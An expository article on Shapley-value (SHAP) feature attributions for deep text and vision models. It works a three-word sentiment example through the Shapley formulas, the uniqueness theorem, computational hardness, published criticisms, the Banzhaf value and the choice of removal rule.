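# Shapley-value explanations (SHAP) for deep sequence and vision models

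## Scoring the parts of an input with the Shapley value

SHAP, short for Shapley additive explanations, explains a single prediction of a machine-learning model by giving each part of the input a score. If a model classifies a film review as negative, SHAP gives each word a number for how far, and in which direction, it moved the model's output. These scores are Shapley values, which come from cooperative game theory, the study of what groups of players can gain together and how they might divide the gain. For example, suppose a company's daily profit depends on which employees come to work. An employee's Shapley value is the amount by which profit rises when that employee joins, taken as a weighted average over all the groups of colleagues who might already be there. SHAP replaces the profit with the model's output, and the employees with words, pixels or image patches.

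The American mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced the value in a 1951 RAND Corporation memorandum and published it in 1953 in *A value for n-person games*. He reasoned that players should be able to put a value on the prospect of having to play a game, and he derived that value from three axioms. In *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics* (1967), he described it as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random". Machine learning researchers began using it to explain single predictions much later. In *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory* (2010), Štrumbelj and Kononenko showed that their method for explaining any classifier produced exactly the Shapley values. Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee named the SHAP framework in 2017.

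### Features, coalitions and the value function

Scores are easy to find for some models, such as linear ones. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) begins with a linear model, whose output is a constant plus a sum of terms, each an input value multiplied by its coefficient. The score of an input can simply be its term, which is how much the output changes when that input goes from zero to its actual value. A deep network has no such terms, because it passes the input through many non-linear operations, in which the effect of one word can depend on all the others. SHAP therefore runs the network on versions of the input with parts missing and compares the outputs.

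The features are the parts of the input that receive scores, and the analyst chooses them. In a text model, a feature is usually a word or a token (one of the word pieces into which a language model splits its text). In a model of a signal, such as a heart trace or an audio recording, it is a time step or a stretch of neighbouring steps. A convolutional network, which slides small filters across an image, takes pixels as its input, and an image of 224 by 224 pixels has 50,176 of them. A vision transformer first cuts the image into square patches, then handles each patch much as a language model handles a token. *Learning to Estimate Shapley Values with Vision Transformers* (Covert, Kim and Lee, 2022) gives the typical layout as 196 patches, in 14 rows of 14, each 16 pixels on a side. *L-Shapley and C-Shapley* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2018) treats words and time steps as points on a line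 and pixels as points on a grid. This arrangement matters because neighbouring features tend to affect each other more than distant ones do.

A coalition is a subset S of the features that the analyst keeps while removing the rest. The value function v(S) is the model's output, as one number, when only the features in S remain. Because a network needs a complete input, the analyst has to define v(S) by choosing a removal rule, a procedure for replacing the missing features, such as putting a padding symbol in place of a word.

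Take an imaginary classifier that estimates whether a review is positive, and give it the three words "not very good". Let v be the log-odds of a positive review, that is, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the probability that the classifier assigns to "positive". Log-odds of 0 mean an even chance. Positive values favour a positive review, negative values a negative one, and each step of 1 multiplies the odds by about 2.7. Three words make eight coalitions:

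| Words kept | v (log-odds) | Probability of "positive" |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0.50 |
| not | 0 | 0.50 |
| very | 0 | 0.50 |
| good | 2 | 0.88 |
| not very | 0 | 0.50 |
| very good | 3 | 0.95 |
| not good | −2 | 0.12 |
| not very good | −1 | 0.27 |

The numbers are invented but roughly match English usage, in which "very" strengthens "good", "not" reverses it, and "not very good" is a milder complaint than "not good".

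### Adding the words in every order

The contribution of "good" to the final −1 depends on which words are already present. It raises the log-odds by 2 on its own and by 3 when added to "very", but lowers them by 2 when added to "not" and by 1 when added to "not very". Each of these differences is a marginal contribution, the change in v when one feature joins a coalition. There are four of them, but the explanation can give "good" only one score.

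Scoring each word on its own gives "not" a score of 0, which is almost certainly wrong. Chen, Song and colleagues make the same point with a real film review that calls a film "not heartwarming". "Not" carries no sentiment in isolation, but the negative verdict depends heavily on it.

Alternatively, one could start from the complete input and remove a single feature. The resulting fall in the output is that feature's occlusion score, also called its leave-one-out score. Here "not" scores −1 − 3 = −4, "very" scores −1 − (−2) = +1 and "good" scores −1 − 0 = −1. Occlusion needs very few model runs, but its scores can be badly misleading when features duplicate each other. Štrumbelj and Kononenko illustrate this with the logical expression "1 OR 1". The result is still certain to be 1 when either value is hidden, so both values get an occlusion score of zero, even though together they determine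 the result.

The Shapley value uses every coalition that a feature can join. Start from nothing, add the words one by one, credit each word with the change it makes on arrival, and repeat for every possible order:

| Order of adding | not | very | good |
|---|---|---|---|
| not, very, good | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| not, good, very | 0 | +1 | −2 |
| very, not, good | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| very, good, not | −4 | 0 | +3 |
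| good, not, very | −4 | +1 | +2 |
| good, very, not | −4 | +1 | +2 |
| **Average** | **−2** | **+0.5** | **+0.5** |

In the fifth row, for example, "good" raises the log-odds from 0 to 2, "not" lowers them to −2, and "very" raises them to −1. Every row sums to −1 because each order begins at 0, the output for no words, and ends at −1, the output for all three, so the averages also sum to −1. This property is called efficiency, and it is one of the conditions that single out the Shapley value from other ways of dividing the credit.

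The score of +0.5 for "good", which may look odd in a mild complaint, is an average of very different effects. In half of the orders, "good" is added before "not" and raises the output by 2 or 3, while in the other half it is added after "not" and lowers the output by 1 or 2. A single score cannot show that spread. In the "1 OR 1" example, averaging corrects occlusion's error. If each hidden value is equally likely to be 0 or 1, the result is 1 with probability 3/4 when both are hidden. Knowing both values raises that probability by 1/4, and Štrumbelj and Kononenko obtain a score of 1/8 for each.

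The scores also depend on the units of v. Covert and colleagues explain the probability of a class, while Chen, Song and colleagues use a log-probability. Applying the same averaging to the probabilities in the table above, instead of the log-odds, gives about −0.355 for "not" and +0.062 each for "very" and "good", which add up to the drop from 0.50 to 0.27. The order of importance stays the same in this case, but the score for "not" is now nearly six times the size of the score for "good", compared with four times on the log-odds scale.

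### Three ways to write the same value

Write N for the set of all features, d for their number and φᵢ for the Shapley value of feature i. The table of orders corresponds to the permutation form:

$$\phi_i=\frac{1}{d!}\sum_{O}\Bigl[v\bigl(\mathrm{Pre}_i(O)\cup\{i\}\bigr)-v\bigl(\mathrm{Pre}_i(O)\bigr)\Bigr]$$

The sum runs over all d! orders O, and Preᵢ(O) is the set of features that come before i in that order. Many orders repeat the same comparison. What matters to feature i is which features precede it, and their order among themselves makes no difference. A given set S comes first, with i immediately after it, in |S|! × (d − |S| − 1)! of the orders. Collecting these gives the subset form:

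$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

For "not" there are four subsets. The empty set has weight 1/3, "very" alone and "good" alone have weight 1/6 each, and "very good" has weight 1/3. The marginal contributions are 0, 0, −4 and −4, so the score is −4/6 − 4/3 = −2, as before. Weighting the subsets this way is the same as averaging the marginal contributions within each subset size and then averaging over the sizes, which is how Chen, Song and colleagues write the formula. Very small and very large subsets each get a large weight because there are few of them.

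A third form starts from interactions, effects that appear only when several features are present together. Game theorists call the quantity below a Harsanyi dividend, after the economist John Harsanyi. For any non-empty set T,

$$I(T)=\sum_{W\subseteq T}(-1)^{|T|-|W|}\,v(W),\qquad \phi_i=\sum_{T\ni i}\frac{I(T)}{|T|}$$

The left-hand formula subtracts from the output for T everything that smaller groups within T already account for. For a single feature, the term is that feature's effect on its own. In the example, "good" has a term of +2. "Not" and "good" together produce −2, while their separate effects add up to 0 + 2, so their interaction is −4. "Very" and "good" together produce 3, while their separate effects add up to 2, so their interaction is +1. All the other terms are zero, including the one for all three words, because 2 − 4 + 1 already equals their combined output of −1.

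The right-hand formula splits each interaction equally among its members. "Not" receives half of −4, and "very" receives half of +1. "Good" receives its own 2 plus half of −4 and half of +1, for a total of 0.5. *Does a Neural Network Really Encode Symbolic Concepts?* (2023) states this equal division for neural networks. Štrumbelj and Kononenko had started from it as their definition and then proved that it agrees with the subset form. The two agree because an interaction enters the output when its last member arrives, and each member is last equally often over all orders.

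This form helps show what a Shapley score merges. *HarsanyiNet* (2023) describes each interaction as an AND relation among its members, and the interactions sum to the network's output minus its output for an empty input. The interactions show that "good" is favourable by itself and that pairing it with "not" makes the phrase unfavourable, which the three scores alone do not reveal. Dividing an interaction equally is also a convention, since the classifier's outputs do not determine whether "not" or "good" should be assigned more of the −4.

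### Why exact scores are expensive

The example took eight model runs, one for each coalition. With d features there are 2ᵈ coalitions, because each feature is either in or out.

| Features (d) | Example | Coalitions (2ᵈ) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | "not very good" | 8 |
| 16 | a sentence of 16 words, or an image cut into 4 × 4 blocks | 65,536 |
| 196 | the patches of a typical vision transformer | about 10⁵⁹ |

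Sixteen features are manageable on a fast model, but 196 would take more than 10⁴² years at a billion runs per second. Switching formulas does not generally help. The permutation form uses the same 65,536 outputs for 16 features but has even more terms, one for each of about 21 trillion orders. The interaction form has one term for every non-empty coalition, and it takes little compute only if one knows in advance that most interactions are zero, as four of the seven are in the example.

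Sampling some of the coalitions or orders reduces the amount of computation, but it can still be large. Štrumbelj and Kononenko sampled orders on a laptop and needed more than an hour to explain one prediction of a boosted classifier with 279 features. On vision transformers, Covert and colleagues found that KernelSHAP, a widely used sampling method, took more than 100,000 samples to converge.

A cleverer algorithm probably can't avoid the enumeration for neural networks in general. Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues (2025), in *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values*, proved that exact computation is intractable for several kinds of network, under standard assumptions of complexity theory, even when the missing features take their values from a single fixed reference input. *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks* (2025) shows that one hidden layer is enough to make the computation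 intractable for networks whose weights and activations take only two values, when features are removed by averaging over random inputs. The argument uses efficiency, the property that the scores sum to the network's output for the given input minus its average output over all inputs. A fast way to compute the scores would therefore also give a fast way to compute that average. For a network with yes-or-no outputs, the average gives the number of inputs that produce a "yes", and counting those inputs is as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula, which has no known fast method.

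These results describe the worst case, and scores for a particular network can be easier to compute. Boetius, Bassan and colleagues (2026), in *Verified SHAP*, take advantage of this by handling coalitions in groups. For "not", the four possible coalitions form two groups of two, depending on whether they contain "good". Adding "not" changes the output by −4 when "good" is present and has no effect otherwise. Each group carries half of the total weight, so the score is −2, and the calculation needs only one figure per group. On a real network, the algorithm computes guaranteed upper and lower bounds on the marginal contribution across a whole group, then splits the group further if the bounds are too far apart. On tabular and image benchmarks, the researchers report exact scores for search spaces orders of magnitude larger than earlier exact methods could handle. The running time can still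 grow exponentially with the number of features, and the method needs access to the network's layers to compute its bounds.

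## The additive explanation model and its uniqueness theorem

Exact Shapley values take many model runs to compute, but Lundberg and Lee (2017) argued in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* that no other way of dividing the credit among features is as good. They showed that six existing methods all explain a prediction as a sum with one term per feature. They then proved that, under three conditions, only the Shapley values can serve as the terms.

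### A small linear model for one prediction

Lundberg and Lee treat an explanation as a model in its own right, much simpler than the network and meant to approximate it for one input. This explanation model takes d binary variables z′ᵢ, one per feature, with 1 for a feature that is present and 0 for one that is missing:

$$g(z')=\phi_0+\sum_{i=1}^{d}\phi_i z'_i$$

The constant φ₀ is the output when every feature is missing, and φᵢ is the score of feature i. The mapping hₓ converts each pattern of ones and zeros into a complete input for the network. The network's output for that input is v(S), where S is the set of features marked 1.

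For "not very good", the Shapley values make φ₀ equal to 0 and give "not" a score of −2 and the other two words +0.5 each. The explanation model then compares with the classifier as follows:

| Words kept | Classifier, v | Explanation model, g |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| not | 0 | −2 |
| very | 0 | 0.5 |
| good | 2 | 0.5 |
| not very | 0 | −1.5 |
| very good | 3 | 1 |
| not good | −2 | −1.5 |
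| not very good | −1 | −1 |

The additive explanation and the model agree only on the empty input and the whole phrase, because a sum of separate terms cannot express that "not" matters only when "good" is present.

Many methods fit this form. They differ in what a 0 stands for and in how they arrive at the scores:

| Method | What a 0 stands for | Where the scores come from |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | a word count of zero, or an image region filled with the average of neighbouring pixels | a weighted linear regression on the outputs for many masked copies of the input |
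| DeepLIFT | a reference value that the user chooses | a backward pass that divides up the difference between the output and the output for the reference input |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | the value zero | the same as DeepLIFT with every neuron's reference activation set to zero |
| Shapley regression values | a feature left out of training | the Shapley formula, applied to models retrained on every subset of features |
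| Shapley sampling values, quantitative input influence | values drawn from data | the Shapley formula, estimated by sampling |

Štrumbelj and Kononenko developed Shapley sampling values. Lundberg and Lee noticed that LIME and the two backward-pass methods, which came from quite different ideas, produce explanations of the same form, so game theory could be used to compare them.

### Three properties and one solution

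Lundberg and Lee ask for three properties:

- Local accuracy: with all the features of the input present, g equals the network's output. This is the efficiency property under another name.
- Missingness: a feature that is absent from the input being explained has a score of zero.
- Consistency: if the network changes so that a feature's marginal contribution to every coalition rises or stays the same, the feature's score does not fall.

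Suppose a retrained classifier gives "very" an effect of +2 instead of +1 whenever "good" is present. Consistency then requires the score for "very" to be at least as high as before, and its Shapley value rises from 0.5 to 1. Missingness does not constrain this example because all three words are present, but Lundberg and Lee need it to apply results about games to additive explanations.

Their Theorem 1 states that, for a given mapping hₓ, exactly one additive explanation has all three properties, and its scores are the Shapley values. Any additive method that produces different scores therefore violates at least one of the properties. DeepLIFT satisfies local accuracy and missingness, so it violates consistency wherever its scores differ from the Shapley values. LIME sets its regression weights heuristically and can violate local accuracy, consistency or both. Occlusion satisfies consistency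 because each of its scores is a single marginal contribution, but it violates local accuracy, since its scores for "not very good" add up to −4 when the output is −1.

The theorem rests on a 1985 result by the economist Peyton Young, who proved that the Shapley value is the only division that satisfies efficiency, symmetry, and a monotonicity condition much like consistency. Symmetry requires equal scores for features that make the same contribution to every coalition.

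The three-word example illustrates the argument. Its interaction terms are +2 for "good" alone, −4 for "not" with "good", and +1 for "very" with "good". Consistency, applied in both directions, implies that a word with the same marginal contributions in two classifiers has the same score in both. The contributions of "not" all come from the −4 term, so "not" must have the same score in a classifier with only that term. In that classifier, "very" has no effect and scores zero, while "not" and "good" are interchangeable, so by symmetry each scores −2. The same reasoning gives "very" half of +1, or 0.5. "Good" belongs to all three terms, so its score is found last. Efficiency requires the three scores to sum to −1, so "good" scores −1 + 2 − 0.5 = 0.5.

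The uniqueness theorem depends on symmetry, but Lundberg and Lee leave it off their list of properties because they regard it as redundant in their setting. *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025) restores a restricted form of it as a fourth condition, and a simple counterexample suggests that this is right. In the counterexample, each word's score is its marginal contribution when the words are added in one fixed order, say "not", then "very", then "good". The scores are 0, 0 and −1. They sum to the output, and a word's score cannot fall if its contributions rise in every coalition. This rule has all three listed properties, but its scores are not the Shapley values.

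Few people would object to symmetry, which requires treating interchangeable features alike, but Frye, Feige and Rowat propose giving it up in order to use causal knowledge. Their proposal, discussed in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020), averages only over orders in which causes come before their effects.

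### From the theorem to a recommendation

A theorem about scores does not by itself tell anyone which scores to use. The case for SHAP needs a longer argument:

1. An explanation of a prediction should be additive, with one score per feature.
2. The scores should have local accuracy, missingness and consistency (and, it seems, symmetry).
3. For a given value function, only the Shapley values have these properties.
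4. Therefore the explanation should consist of Shapley values.

The mathematics supports only the third step. Requiring additivity is a choice about format, and it has a drawback whenever features interact. Kumar and colleagues give the extreme case of a model that multiplies its inputs together, where the inputs are independent and average zero. If even one input is missing, the expected output is zero, so every input receives an equal share of the output, f(x)/d, whatever its size. With inputs of 10 and 0.1, for example, the output is 1 and each input scores 0.5. These equal scores don't show that raising the smaller input by 0.1 would double the output, while raising the larger one by 0.1 would increase it by only 1 percent. They can still be defended as fair, since removing either input reduces the expected output to zero.

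Kumar and colleagues also criticise an axiom in Shapley's original proof, additivity, which says that a player's values in two games must add up to the player's value in the combined game. They cite a game theory textbook that calls it "not nearly so innocent as the other two" axioms. Without additivity, the other axioms would also allow an equal split of the output among all features that have any effect. Young's version of the proof is a good reply because it rules out the equal split without assuming additivity. In "not very good", an equal split would give each word −1/3, so "very" would receive a negative score even though it never lowers the output (its marginal contributions are 0, 0, +1 and +1).

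Consistency is easier to defend than additivity, but it concerns comparisons between models. Someone reading one explanation of one network makes no such comparison and might willingly give up consistency for a more useful property. Consistency matters more to a developer who compares explanations before and after retraining.

Consistency can also matter when the network stays the same. In *Shapley in Context*, Chen and Guo (2026) study FinBERT, a language model tuned for financial text, and measure sentiment as the probability of "positive" minus the probability of "negative". They treat the same announcement about two companies as two functions and compare them. When the announcement reports stable earnings, the word "earnings" scores 0.61 for Coca-Cola and 0.36 for Amazon. Their condition for comparing these scores, which they call first-order monotonic dominance, is essentially consistency.

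Chen and Guo prove several guarantees for Shapley values computed against a fixed baseline, a reference text that supplies replacements for removed words. If a word gives a higher output than its replacement in every context, its score cannot be negative. If one word gives an output at least as high as another in every context, substituting the first for the second cannot lower the score at that position. In a sentence about "strong" quarterly earnings, "strong" scores 0.95 and "earnings" 0.05. Changing "strong" to "stable" lowers the adjective's score to 0.57 and raises the score of "earnings" to 0.34. Shapley values do not satisfy a further proposed guarantee, which would allow comparisons between different features in different models, such as the importance of gross margin for Amazon and of earnings for Tesla.

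These results are somewhat reassuring, but their condition must hold "in every context", which is demanding. Negation is enough to break it, as when "good" follows "not". The guarantees also hold for any average of marginal contributions with fixed non-negative weights that depend only on coalition size, so they are not a reason to prefer the Shapley value to similar averages.

The value function in the third step is a choice. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, make this explicit by restating the theorem with the value function fixed in advance. Their example is a model that multiplies two inputs, both equal to 1. Each input scores 1/2 against a baseline of (0, 0), but the second receives all the credit against (1, 0) because the first already matches the baseline. The theorem does not determine which baseline is right or, more generally, how to remove a feature.

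The uniqueness theorem also takes the list of features as given. Kumar and colleagues show that adding an exact copy of a feature can change the scores even when the predictions stay the same. Suppose the scores are based on the expected output given the known features, and that knowing both A and B raises this by 6, while knowing either alone has no effect. A and B then score 3 each. If we add C, a copy of B, A's score rises to 4, while B and C score 1 each, so together they receive less than B did alone.

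### How people divide the credit

Lundberg and Lee supported the theorem with two small user studies, in which Amazon Mechanical Turk participants assigned credit for the output of a simple model. In one study, 30 people considered a sickness score that was 5 with fever or cough alone, 2 with both and 0 with neither. When both are present, the first symptom counted adds 5 and the second subtracts 3. Averaging over the two orders gives each symptom a Shapley value of +1.

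In the other study, 52 people read about three men who together earned money based on the highest score any of them got on a set of questions. The men answered 5, 4 and 0 questions correctly, and the profit was $5. The first man adds $5 if he comes before the second and $1 if he comes after, which averages $3. The second adds $4 or nothing, which averages $2, and the third adds nothing. Lundberg and Lee found that the most common answer in each group agreed much more closely with SHAP than with LIME or DeepLIFT.

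The agreement is evidence that the Shapley value matches a shared sense of fairness in small problems. But the participants had only two or three features and a simple rule they could fully understand. They were also asked to divide credit, which is the problem Shapley set out to solve. The agreement doesn't show whether the scores help people understand a network that takes hundreds of tokens as input and whose behaviour they don't already know.

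In the sickness example, both symptoms have positive scores, yet removing either one raises the sickness score from 2 to 5. A division of credit that seems reasonable can therefore mislead someone who wants to know what would happen if a feature were absent.

Kumar and colleagues cite two studies of people using SHAP. Kaur and colleagues found that many data scientists misunderstood what SHAP's output represents but still used it to judge whether a model was ready to deploy. Weerts and colleagues found no evidence that SHAP helped people assess whether predictions were correct.

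### Credit for irrelevant features

*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) raises a more formal objection, based on logic. It calls a feature relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal set of features that guarantees the prediction whatever values the other features take, and irrelevant otherwise. A set is minimal if dropping any feature from it would break the guarantee.

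Huang and Marques-Silva give an example with three binary inputs. The output equals x₂ when x₁ is 1, and x₃ when x₁ is 0. For the input (1, 0, 1), the values of x₁ and x₂ guarantee an output of 0, so x₃ is irrelevant. Yet x₃ has a Shapley value of 1/8 when v(S) is defined as the average output when the features outside S take random values. For the input (1, 1, 1), x₁ is relevant but has a Shapley value of zero, because its marginal contributions of +1/4 and −1/4 cancel.

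*A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that such cases, in which an irrelevant feature has a larger score than a relevant one, exist for yes-or-no functions of any number of variables. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) traces the problem to the coalitions, because every group of players is acceptable in a game but some sets of features should perhaps not count towards an explanation.

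The calculations are correct, so the dispute is about what "importance" means. With nothing else known, learning that x₃ is 1 raises the average output from 1/2 to 3/4. The Shapley value includes that effect because it averages how much each feature changes the output over every set of other features that might already be known. Relevance depends only on whether a feature is needed to guarantee the final answer. The Shapley value is guaranteed to be zero only for features that never change v, and x₃ does change it.

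*Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) acknowledges two further replies, that its examples are small and that the value function can be defined in other ways. A different definition does not necessarily help. With an all-zero baseline, the score of x₃ for (1, 0, 1) grows to 1/2, while the relevant feature x₂ scores zero because its value matches the baseline.

Huang and Marques-Silva propose ranking features by how often they appear in the minimal guaranteeing sets, with more weight on smaller sets. Irrelevant features then score zero, but the number of sets can grow exponentially. Their criticism is decisive for a reader who needs a guarantee about one prediction, but much weaker for one who wants to know how evidence builds up across partly masked inputs.

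### What a score implies about changing a feature

A feature can have a positive score even when increasing it would lower the output, though people often read a positive score as a sign that the output would rise. Kumar and colleagues give a one-feature example, f(x) = 2 − (x − 1)², where x comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. At x = 1 the output is 2 and the average output is 0, so the feature scores +2. The output is at its maximum there, so any change to x lowers it.

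*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a general result about this kind of failure. The result covers every method that is complete and linear, including SHAP. A method is complete if its scores sum to the output minus the average output over the baseline inputs. It is linear if, whenever a model is a sum of separate functions of single features, each feature's score depends only on its own function.

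Suppose a user sees a feature's score and must decide whether the output rises or falls as that feature increases slightly. A decision rule's sensitivity and specificity are its rates of correct answers for models whose output rises and models whose output falls, each taken in the worst case over all the models considered. The theorem shows that if the scores come from a complete and linear method, these two rates add up to at most 1 for any rule, which random guessing already achieves.

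The proof is easiest to see with a single feature, where completeness makes the score equal to f(x) minus the average output over the baseline inputs. Changing the model far from x, where some of the baseline inputs lie, can then produce any score without affecting the model's behaviour near x. A model that rises near x and one that falls there can therefore have the same score. The theorem requires only that the model class be flexible enough to include such altered models, as neural networks of reasonable size generally are.

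Bilodeau and colleagues also tested trained networks, because a worst case may not describe the networks people train. They trained ten networks for each of eight datasets. Three of the datasets contained images: handwritten digits (MNIST), clothing (Fashion-MNIST) and small colour photographs (CIFAR-10). They used SHAP to predict whether raising or lowering one feature would increase the output, and whether the output was sensitive to that feature at all. SHAP was close to random guessing in almost every experiment.

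The image experiments are only weak evidence against SHAP in particular. The features were single pixels, changed by up to 10 percent of their range, and SHAP was approximated by masking groups of pixels. Gradients, the slopes of the output with respect to each pixel, also did no better than chance on the images, although simple local methods sometimes clearly beat SHAP on tabular data. The experiments are better evidence that a user cannot infer the effect of a small pixel change from any of these scores.

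The theorem as stated concerns features that vary continuously, whereas a word is usually either present or removed. A similar gap still appears in the three-word example, where "good" scores +0.5 but deleting it raises the log-odds from −1 to 0. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what question to answer and then testing the model directly. They calculate that, if there is a limit on how fast the output can change, about 20,000 model runs are enough to check ten pixels for a small effect and detect over 90 percent of real effects with no false alarms. Testing the effect of deleting a single word takes one extra run.

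*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no feature ranking can be faithful, stable and complete at once when features are strongly correlated. The proof relies on the fact that equally good models can depend on different features. Even a ranking that correctly describes one trained network may therefore change after retraining.

### The Banzhaf value

The Banzhaf value, another concept from cooperative game theory, drops efficiency, the requirement that the scores sum to the prediction, but keeps most of the Shapley value's other properties. As Sarpong and Commey explain, it averages a feature's marginal contributions with equal weight on every coalition, while the Shapley value puts equal weight on every order of arrival. It still satisfies symmetry and consistency, and gives zero to a feature that never changes the output.

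For "not very good", the two values are identical. The marginal contributions of "good", for example, are 2, 3, −2 and −1, and their unweighted average is 0.5. The values agree because no interaction in the example involves more than two words, and both methods split a two-word interaction in half. They differ on larger interactions. If three words add 12 to the output only when all three are present, the Shapley value gives each word 4, while the Banzhaf value gives each word 3 and leaves 3 unassigned. For an effect that needs ten words at once, the Banzhaf scores add up to about 2 percent of the effect.

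The Banzhaf scores are the coefficients of the linear model with the smallest total squared error when all coalitions are weighted equally and the constant φ₀ is free to vary. For the three words, the best φ₀ is 0.75 instead of 0. This makes the model wrong by 0.75 for both the empty input and the full phrase, which the Shapley explanation reproduces exactly. However, the fitted model's total squared error over all eight coalitions is 8.5, compared with 13 for the Shapley explanation.

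## What it means to remove a word or an image patch

The uniqueness theorem applies only after the analyst has chosen a removal rule, which specifies what replaces missing features. Each removal rule defines its own value function and therefore its own game, so a single prediction can have many sets of Shapley values.

The outputs listed for "not very good" include log-odds of 3 when "not" is missing, which is plausible if the analyst simply deletes the word. Suppose the analyst instead replaces it with words that often come before "very good" in reviews, and averages the outputs. If one replacement in five is "not" and the rest are neutral, the average is 0.2 × (−1) + 0.8 × 3 = 2.2. Changing only this one of the eight outputs moves the score of "not" from −2 to about −1.73 and the scores of "very" and "good" from +0.5 to about +0.37 each. The score of "not" moves closer to zero because the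 replacement is sometimes "not" itself.

### Three value functions

Most removal rules are versions of three definitions. Write x for the input being explained, x_S for its values on the kept features, S̄ for the set of removed features, and X for a random input from the data:

$$v_{\text{cond}}(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S\bigr]$$

$$v_{\text{marg}}(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})\bigr]$$

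$$v_{\text{base}}(S)=f(x_S,x'_{\bar S})$$

The conditional expectation averages the output over inputs that share the kept values. If the analyst keeps the left half of a photograph, these inputs are all the natural photographs with that left half. The marginal expectation fills in the right half from randomly chosen photographs, whether or not the halves fit together, and averages the output. The single baseline always fills in the missing values from the same reference input x′, such as a black image or a row of padding symbols.

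Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values with the conditional expectation. Because it is hard to compute, they replaced it in two steps:

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S\bigr]\;\approx\;\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})\bigr]\;\approx\;f\bigl(x_S,\mathbb{E}[X_{\bar S}]\bigr)$$

The first step assumes that the features are independent, so the kept values carry no information about the missing ones. The second assumes that the model is linear, so averaging the outputs gives the same result as running the model once on the averaged input. The result is a single baseline, the average input.

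Feature independence and model linearity are both unrealistic assumptions for deep networks on text or images. Neighbouring words are strongly correlated, as are neighbouring pixels. When a model is nonlinear, its average output can differ from its output for the average input. For example, if a model squares an input that is equally likely to be −1 or 1, its average output is 1, but its output for the average input is 0. For words, it is unclear what the average input would be, because, as Chen and colleagues note, the mean of a discrete feature generally has no natural interpretation.

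As a result, "SHAP values" can refer to any of the three. In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) argue that this variety makes the uniqueness result meaningless as a reason to choose one set of scores. In their 2026 survey of attribution methods, Sarpong and Commey write that the value function is often the most consequential choice in a Shapley explanation. The conditional and marginal definitions agree for every model only when the features are independent.

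### Two features that always agree

A small example from Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, shows how far apart the definitions can be. A model takes two binary features and returns the first, f(x₁, x₂) = x₁. In the data the two features are always equal, and each value occurs half of the time. For the input (1, 1), the outputs and scores are as follows, with a baseline of (0, 0) added for comparison:

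| Features kept | Conditional | Marginal | Baseline (0, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| x₁ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ | 1 | 1/2 | 0 |
| both | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Score of x₁** | **1/4** | **1/2** | **1** |
| **Score of x₂** | **1/4** | **0** | **0** |

Under conditional removal, knowing that x₂ is 1 implies that x₁ is 1 too, so x₂ gets as much credit as x₁ even though the model uses only x₁. Marginal removal breaks the link between the two features and gives all the credit to x₁. Both attributions satisfy the Shapley axioms, because the axioms apply to the value function v, and under conditional removal x₂ changes v although it never changes the model's output f.

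### True to the data or true to the model

Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) argue for conditional removal in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*. Marginal removal runs the network on spliced inputs, such as a handwritten digit with half its pixels taken from another digit. The network wasn't trained on such inputs, so its outputs on them may be a poor guide to how it handles real ones.

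One test used synthetic data where the right explanation was known. Each data point had 20 features, which normally all clustered around the same value, either 0 or 1. In 1 percent of the points, the first five features clustered around the opposite value, and a standard outlier detector learned to find these points with perfect accuracy. A correct explanation of an outlier should give its five largest scores to those five features. Marginal removal produced incorrect explanations for a quarter of the outliers when the data had very little noise, and for two-thirds at the highest noise level. Conditional removal made far fewer errors. The test is unusually hard on marginal removal because splicing breaks correlations, which is exactly what the detector is trained to detect. Still, the problem may extend to image classifiers, since they aren't trained on spliced images either.

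Their other main experiment concerns hidden discrimination. They trained a network on census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, then fine-tuned it with a penalty for changing its output when the person's recorded sex was switched. The original and fine-tuned networks made the same prediction for 98.5 percent of people. Averaged over the data, the marginal score for sex fell to zero, while the conditional scores stayed similar. An auditor relying on marginal scores would conclude that the network had stopped treating men and women differently, although its decisions had barely changed.

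Janzing and colleagues defend marginal removal with a causal argument. A model's inputs cause its output, regardless of how the things they represent affect each other in the world. To find the effect of some inputs, one should set them by hand and let the others vary as they usually do. Setting an input by hand breaks its connection to the other inputs, so those should be averaged over their marginal distribution. A conditional average mixes the effect of an input with the effects of other inputs correlated with it. On this view, Lundberg and Lee's approximation is better than the definition it approximates, and trying to improve SHAP by estimating the conditional expectation more accurately is a mistake.

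Sundararajan and Najmi point out that conditional removal can give a large score to a feature the model doesn't use. If a rule forbids using that feature, an auditor could wrongly accuse the model of breaking it. They fitted a linear model to records of 442 diabetes patients, and it used only three of the ten features. Conditional removal gave non-zero scores to the other seven.

They also show that when data are sparse, conditional scores can be the same for every feature, whatever the model does. If no other patient shares any of a patient's exact measurements, fixing a single measurement leaves only that patient in the average. Whichever feature comes first in an order then gets all the credit, and averaging over the orders gives every feature an equal score. Adding a tiny amount of noise to the diabetes data is enough to cause this. The objection applies to estimates that look for exact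 matches in the data, not to the definition of conditional scores. However, no dataset contains many photographs with exactly the same left half, so anyone who wants conditional scores for images has to trust a second model to fill in the missing part.

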